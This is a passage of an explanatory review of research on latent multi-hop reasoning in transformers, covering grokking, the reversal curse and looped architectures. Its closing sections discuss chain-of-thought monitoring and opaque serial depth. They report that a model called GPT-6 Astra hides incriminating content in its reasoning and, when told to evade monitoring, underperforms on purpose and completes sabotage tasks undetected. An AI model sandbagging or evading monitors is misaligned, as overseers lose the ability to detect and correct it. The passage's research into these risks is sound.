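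Researchers disagree more about the remedy. In *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, Venuto and Venuto (2026) kept the standard design and changed the training data. They showed the model every atomic fact a second time, with a placeholder in front that moved it to the position of a second hop. On a small set of 200 entities, out-of-distribution accuracy became perfect, even though no two-hop training examples contained the out-of-distribution facts. The method failed if only those facts appeared in the new format, or if the researchers removed all the two-hop examples.

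These results support Wang's diagnosis but cast doubt on the conclusion that the architecture has to change. The evidence is weaker for larger sets of entities. With Wang's original 2,000, accuracy improved but did not become perfect in the training steps the researchers ran. The method also requires presenting every fact in a special way, whereas shared weights let the model reuse a fact it has learned only once.

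### More hops, and real facts

Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, extended the task to chains of three and four facts. In their larger data set, 20,000 two-hop questions were enough for near-perfect accuracy. Three hops required 200,000 questions, and four hops required 2 million.

The main cause was the number of possible relation sequences. With 20 relations, there are 400 sequences of two and 160,000 sequences of four. When the researchers allowed only one relation at each of the first two hops, the model learned four-hop questions from the original 20,000. Teaching shorter chains first also helped, reducing the data needed for four hops from a hundred times the original amount to five times.

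Yao and colleagues also found evidence for Wang's layered circuit. In a model that had learned four hops, changing the first intermediate entity had the most effect in the first layer, and later entities mattered in progressively deeper layers. Longer chains should therefore need deeper networks. The researchers proved a lower limit on the number of layers for some sets of relations, L ≥ k/(8pdH), where k is the number of hops, p the numerical precision in bits, d the length of each internal state, and H the number of attention heads in a layer. The proof assumes that the attention pattern does not depend on the starting entity.

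This limit is very weak for models of practical size. For the smallest GPT-2 (d = 768, H = 12), it would require a second layer only for chains longer than 70,000 hops. The experiments on the trained model are better evidence that depth matters for short chains.

Real data also support Wang's claim about the ratio of inferred to atomic facts. In *Grokking in the Wild*, Abramov, Steinbauer and Kasneci (2025) used 2WikiMultiHopQA, a set of questions based on Wikipedia that initially had only about one inferred fact for every two atomic facts. They had a language model write more facts of both kinds, and a small transformer trained on the enlarged set reached 95–100% accuracy at best. It scored nearly perfectly on comparison, the task on which Wang's model also generalized more fully. Even false additions often helped, because they gave the model more examples of the relations, but training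 on them is a problem for a model that is supposed to give true answers.

### A general rule or a narrower skill?

High accuracy on new combinations does not establish that a model has learned a rule it can apply anywhere. In *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts*, Lin, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2 models on chains of additions and subtractions. When the steps always came in order in training, the model calculated each intermediate result internally and solved problems with more steps than it had seen. When the order varied, accuracy on five-step problems fell to about 40%.

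The errors showed that the model was taking a shortcut by stringing the numbers together. If a = 6 + 2, b = a − 3 and c = 4 + b, then 6 + 2 − 3 + 4 gives the right answer. The shortcut fails if b = 3 − a, because a variable is being subtracted. The model solved at least 90% of five-step problems in which it never had to subtract a variable, but no more than 20% when it had to do so once. The prompt contained all the information, so the result is only weak evidence about how models combine stored facts. But it does count against reading Wang's title as a claim about transformers in general.

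He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, questioned the role of grokking, using transformers with shared weights. Their model needed about a million steps to master out-of-distribution composition, but 300,000 were enough when they added two-hop questions that used every out-of-distribution fact in both positions. More complete data can replace much of the long training, which agrees with Wang's result at a ratio of 18.

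He and colleagues go further and argue that grokking does not create a new way of reasoning. In their view, the path through the bridge entity forms early, and long training only brings more facts into it. This conflicts with Wang's account, in which the model first memorizes and then builds the second lookup. But their evidence comes from the logit lens, and Ye and colleagues could use it to read 92.1% of in-distribution bridge entities while their model was still memorizing, so a readable bridge entity does not show that the model uses it. They found that a better sign of reasoning was how similarly the model represented the same bridge entity across different questions.

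In another run, He and colleagues added only the questions with out-of-distribution facts in the second position. Test accuracy rose late, as in grokking, but the model did not reach the correct answers through a recognizable bridge entity. A late rise in accuracy therefore does not prove that a model has formed the circuit Wang described.

Wang and colleagues also taught their trained models 2,000 new atomic facts. Models with the intended circuit could often use a new fact as the first hop right away, but they failed when it was the second hop, even though they had identified the bridge entity correctly. To succeed, they needed either another long period of training or many more examples, whereas someone who understood the rule could apply it to each new fact without more practice.

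## The limits tested again: reversed facts and large language models

A language model can struggle to use even a single fact when a question reverses it. A model that has learned "Tom Smith's wife is Mary Stone" often cannot answer who Mary Stone's husband is. Lukas Berglund and colleagues named this failure the reversal curse in 2023. The failure is surprising because large models are trained on text with many examples of such inverse relations.

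Earlier remedies mostly added reversed or shuffled sentences to the training data, so that the model learned each fact in both directions. In *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, Wang and Sun (2025) asked whether an ordinary transformer could learn the rule of reversal itself.

### Learning to reverse a fact

Wang and Sun invented facts from six pairs of inverse relations and divided the entities into two groups. They trained the model on both directions of every fact about the first group but only one direction of each fact about the second, then tested it on the missing direction. Each entity had its own embedding, the list of numbers that represents a token when it enters the network.

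The researchers scored the models by mean reciprocal rank. The model ranks all candidate answers by probability, and its score for a question is 1 divided by the position of the correct answer. If the correct answers to three questions come first, second and fourth, the mean is (1 + 1/2 + 1/4) / 3 ≈ 0.58. Transformers with 1 to 18 layers scored between 0.81 and 0.98, and generally did better when they had more entities to learn from. Each figure is the best test score from any point in a long training run, so it slightly overstates the models' performance, but guessing among thousands of entities would score close to zero.

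The researchers then gave each entity a two-token name, like a first and last name, with each token shared by ten entities. Accuracy on reversed facts fell to 0.0%, regardless of the number of layers. The rule and the kind of facts had not changed, so the difficulty must come from having to recognize and produce entities by name.

### Two proposed causes

Wang and Sun's first proposed cause is inconsistency in how a model represents an entity. The model represents "Tom Smith" in its lower layers when it reads the name as the subject of a sentence, but in its upper layers when it predicts the name as an answer. If training never connects the two representations, nothing makes the model treat a fact and its reverse as the same information. A model with one embedding per entity has the connection built in. Two-hop composition failed for a similar reason, since the upper layers lacked a copy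 of facts stored in the lower layers.

The second is entanglement, which means that learning about one entity disturbs what the model has stored about others with similar names. Let a and b be the representations of two entities, and let α and β be the patterns of activity that their names produce in the layer below. One training step on both entities changes a by

Δa = −η‖α‖² ∂L/∂a − η(αᵀβ) ∂L/∂b

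Here L is the loss, a measure of the model's error, and η is the step size. The first term moves a in the direction that reduces the error for a. The second term moves a in the direction that reduces the error for b, and its size depends on αᵀβ, the overlap between the two patterns.

Suppose three units respond to "Mary", "Stone" and "Cole". Mary Stone then produces α = (1, 1, 0) and Mary Cole produces β = (1, 0, 1), so ‖α‖² = 2 and αᵀβ = 1. Suppose the error would fall if Mary Stone's representation moved in the direction (1, 0) and Mary Cole's in the direction (0, 1). With η = 0.1, Mary Stone's representation changes by 0.2 × (1, 0) + 0.1 × (0, 1) = (0.2, 0.1). The change in the second coordinate comes from Mary Cole, because both names contain "Mary". If the names had no token in common, the change would be (0.2, 0).

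The formula describes a single layer and leaves out some of that layer's parts. Wang and Sun expect the distortions to accumulate across layers, so they should be worse in deeper networks.

### Remedies that depend on the designer

To remove the inconsistency, the researchers had the model predict an internal representation of the answer instead of its name. They adapted the approach from the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which Yann LeCun proposed in 2022. The lower layers turn every name into a representation, and the upper layers predict which representation comes next. Training moves the prediction toward the correct entity's representation and away from those of other entities in the same batch. An entity therefore has the same representation whether it is the subject or the answer.

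This model scored 0.864 with one lower and one upper layer, but only 0.230 with three lower and 18 upper layers. Depth had made little difference when each entity had its own embedding, so the drop fits the prediction about entanglement. Sharing each token among more names also lowered scores, and the scores of deeper models could fall almost to zero when each token appeared in 20 names.

Wang and Sun then added a memory layer, a very wide layer in which each name activates only a few units. Different names share almost none of these units, which brings αᵀβ close to zero. The memory layer improved performance much more than widening the ordinary layers to almost the same number of weights, which helped only a little. A memory layer did not help a standard transformer that still predicted names, so inconsistency appears to be the main obstacle.

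The experiments show that removing both suspected causes is enough for small models to succeed on this task. They are weaker evidence about large language models, because Wang and Sun did not measure either cause inside one, and the JEPA design also changes how the model trains. Wang and Sun acknowledge that their solutions rely heavily on human guidance. The designer has to know in advance where in the network the concepts are represented. The memory layer also assumes that every name belongs to a different concept, so it would hinder the model if one person had two names.

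Models also need reversal to solve arithmetic problems in which one sum depends on another. If X is 5, Y is 3, and X plus Y equals Z, a model trained on these facts learns to get from 8 to Z. To use Z in another sum, it has to get from Z to 8. With both remedies, a small model made this reversal repeatedly and solved problems of about 400 to 6,500 facts better than OpenAI's o3-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The comparison was uneven in the same way as in the grokking study, and it had only 20 problems of each size. Gemini made no calculation errors, and seven of the ten mistakes that the researchers examined were guesses it had not checked thoroughly.

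### Real facts in large models

If large language models have the same weaknesses, they should struggle to combine facts without a chain of thought. This is difficult to test with real facts because a model may get the answer right without combining them. For example, when asked which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born, a model might answer "the United States" because it associates her with that country.

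In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2025) excluded questions whose first entity and answer might have appeared together in training text. The best models succeeded 80% of the time when the bridge entity was a country, but only 5% when it was a year. Models can therefore combine some facts internally, but they do this much better with some kinds of facts than with others.

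Models had improved considerably by January 2026. One two-hop question asked for the element whose atomic number equals Nikola Tesla's age at death. He died at 86, so the answer is radon. The questions linked facts that rarely appear together, and always giving the most common answer would have scored below 5%.

| Model | Two hops (%) | Three hops (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7 | 3.9 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31 | 7 |
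| Gemini 3 Pro | 60 | 34 |

All models were at or near chance on four hops. Progress was uneven, since Claude Opus 4 did better than its successor, Opus 4.5. Gemini 3 Pro has no setting that turns its reasoning off, so the test used a workaround and counted any response with visible reasoning as wrong. There is a small chance that some reasoning went unreported, which would make Gemini's scores too high.

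The scores for Opus 4 and Gemini come from prompts in which the numbers from 1 to 300 followed the question. Without these numbers, Gemini scored 46% and 18%, and Opus 4 scored 17% and 5%. The added numbers contain no information about the question, but they give the network more positions at which to compute, so it can do reasoning that does not appear in the text.

### Why invented facts are harder

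Results look much worse on invented facts, which rule out memorized answers. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, fine-tuned four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on facts about fictional people. A model might learn in one place that Russ is married to Hay, and in another that Hay was born in a city called Showing. To teach the models to combine facts, training also included 450 sets of such facts along with a question that combined them and its answer. On the other 243 sets, the models recalled the individual facts and could generally combine them in a chain of thought, but they did no better than chance when they had to answer immediately.

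The researchers tried to fix this in Llama by training the first facts into its lower layers and the second facts into higher ones, but the model still failed. If the order of storage were the only problem, about half the facts should have been in a usable order even without this step. The staged training also weakened the model's recall of single facts, so the test was not clean, but it suggests that storing a fact in the right layers is not always enough.

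Balesni and colleagues suspect that the bridge entity causes the trouble. The model learns to produce "Hay" as an answer and, separately, to look up facts when it reads "Hay". The internal state that produces the name may not work for starting a lookup. A chain of thought avoids the problem because the model writes the name and then reads it back. This mismatch between producing and reading a name is close to the inconsistency that Wang and Sun blame for the reversal curse.

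In the same study, Llama could answer some questions immediately when the two invented facts had appeared in the same training document, although it may then have learned a direct link between Russ and Showing. It also succeeded when both facts were in the prompt, so it did not have to retrieve them from parametric memory.

The clearest success came from combining invented and real facts. For instance, Llama learned that a fictional person's favorite programming language was Scala, and then had to name Scala's creator. It answered about 20% of such questions without a chain of thought. It could recall the real fact only about 65% of the time, so its success rate on questions where it could was probably closer to 30%. No shortcut could explain this, because the person was invented for the experiment.

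Results for real and invented facts may differ because of how often the bridge entity appears in the training data. Scala appears in ordinary text both as the subject of facts and as the answer to questions, which could give the model a representation that works in both roles. Hay appeared in only two separate facts. This explanation is plausible but unproven, and Balesni and colleagues do not settle what causes the difference. Their data also had only one combined fact for every two single ones, far below the ratios at which Wang's small transformers grokked. The failure on invented facts therefore probably understates what a model can do with familiar ones.

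### Running the same layers more than once

Looped transformers, also called recurrent-depth transformers, pass their internal states through the same layers several times before producing a token. This gives them the shared memory that Wang and colleagues recommended in 2024.

Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026), in *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, tested this design on a data set with the same dimensions as Wang's. The team includes Sun and thanks Wang for discussions and for the idea behind one of the tasks. A four-layer model that ran its layers once failed completely on questions with out-of-distribution combinations. When it ran them twice, it learned to answer these questions after about 7,000 passes through the training data, and when it ran them four times, it needed about 2,000. It learned this only after memorizing the training data and then mastering in-distribution combinations.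 An ordinary eight-layer model, which does as much computation as the two-loop version, never learned to answer the out-of-distribution questions.

Extra loops also helped with longer chains. A model trained with eight loops on chains of up to 16 facts could handle chains of up to 24 when it ran more loops at test time. Too many loops made its answers worse, which the researchers call overthinking.

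Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *DiscoLoop*, found a limit to looping with a stricter test. In Kohli and colleagues' data, only 5% of the facts were out-of-distribution, so nearly every entity also took part in combinations during training. Fu and colleagues tested their model on a separate group of 500 entities that were never combined in training. A looped transformer scored 71.1% on in-distribution combinations and only 8.3% on the separate group.

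A missing copy of the second fact cannot explain this, because the second loop uses the same layers that already recall each individual fact. The first loop had found the right bridge entity, which the logit lens decoded with near certainty. But the internal state only weakly resembled that entity's embedding, with a cosine similarity of about 0.3 (1 would mean they point in the same direction). The layers had learned to look up facts from embeddings, but in the second loop they received this different state instead.

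The researchers then blended the state with the embedding of the entity it most resembled, without further training. An approximately equal blend brought accuracy close to 100% on both tests. This is the most direct evidence that a mismatch between how a model represents an entity as output and as input can block reasoning. Wang and Sun had proposed this for other settings, as had Balesni and colleagues. DiscoLoop, a model with the correction built in, reached near-perfect accuracy on both groups through training alone. In a language model with 440 million weights, the same change raised the average benchmark score only from 49.3 to 50.5, so its value outside such puzzles is still uncertain.

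### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI has since brought looping to a widely used model, GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026. Kahn (2026) reported in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future* that part of the model uses recurrent depth. Astra combines facts without written reasoning far better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

One series of questions shows the model's limits. The model has to find the inventor a capital's airport is named after, count the letters in the surname, and name the element with that atomic number. The easiest version names the capital, Belgrade. The others describe it as the last capital on the Danube, on the longest river through Ulm, or on the longest river through Einstein's birth city.

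| Starting point | GPT-6 Astra (%) | GPT-5.6 Sol (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100 | 30 |
| The Danube | 70 | 0 |
| Ulm | 62 | 4 |
| Einstein's birth city | 20 | 0 |

Each figure comes from 20 or 50 attempts, and OpenAI's interface reported no reasoning tokens in any of them. The questions come from a set of only 24, written by hand, so they illustrate the difference between the models but measure it only roughly. Astra did at least as well as Sol on every question in the set.

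Looping could explain the improvement, because it gives a model several chances to retrieve facts from the same layers. Astra differs from Sol in other ways too, and OpenAI attributes the result to greater general ability. No published experiment distinguishes between the two explanations.

### What a chain of thought can still reveal

Developers read chains of thought to check whether a model is planning something it should not do. This works best when the model cannot do the task without writing out its reasoning. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, argue that ordinary transformers provide some assurance that this condition holds. A computation with many successive steps does not fit into a fixed number of layers, so part of it has to pass through the written text. They define opaque serial depth as the length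 of the longest computation a model can do without interpretable intermediate steps.

More loops increase that depth, as do more layers in an ordinary model. A looped model can still write a chain of thought, but it can do more computation before each token, so it may need to write less.

This is why the first reports about Astra's design caused alarm. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if they were true, the company seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network noted that investigators had relied on chains of thought to reconstruct how OpenAI's models attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the company had limited its use of looping. According to *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*, he also said that Astra's hidden serial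 depth was not substantially larger than GPT-4's. Other critics worried more about the precedent than about Astra itself. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project told Pachocki that other companies might go further even if OpenAI did not, and Kahn reports that Kokotajlo called for an industry standard.

If Pachocki's figure is right, depth is an incomplete guide to what a model can do without writing out its reasoning. GPT-4 answered fewer than one in ten of the two-hop questions from January 2026, while Astra can solve some puzzles with several more steps. Wang's experiments suggest that one reason is that a network may have enough layers for a second lookup but lack the fact in the layers where that lookup happens. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* proposes a standard way to calculate depth and supports a call for companies to disclose how much unwritten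 reasoning their designs allow. Such disclosures would be more informative alongside direct tests of what the model can do without writing.

Astra's chain of thought has become a less reliable source. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the model controls what it writes there better than GPT-5.6 Sol does and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform, and sometimes carry out sabotage tasks, without being detected. OpenAI also found Astra better aligned overall, and does not attribute the decline to looping. It concludes that developers need ways to audit models besides reading their reasoning.

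Questions about airports and elements are only a rough proxy for the reasoning that worries safety researchers. Balesni and colleagues note that a model looking for flaws in its own evaluation might have most of the relevant facts in its prompt. Even Llama 3 8B could combine some facts in its prompt without writing out its reasoning, so its failure to combine separately learned facts offers little reassurance. Balesni and colleagues recommend giving models realistic tasks while a second model monitors their chains of thought, to test whether the monitor catches harmful behavior.

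Wang and Sun write in their ethics statement that they foresee no direct negative societal impact from the reversal study, and they do not discuss monitoring in the paper. The study aims to improve parametric memory so that models can draw more conclusions internally. If that succeeds in large models, developers will have less written reasoning to check.
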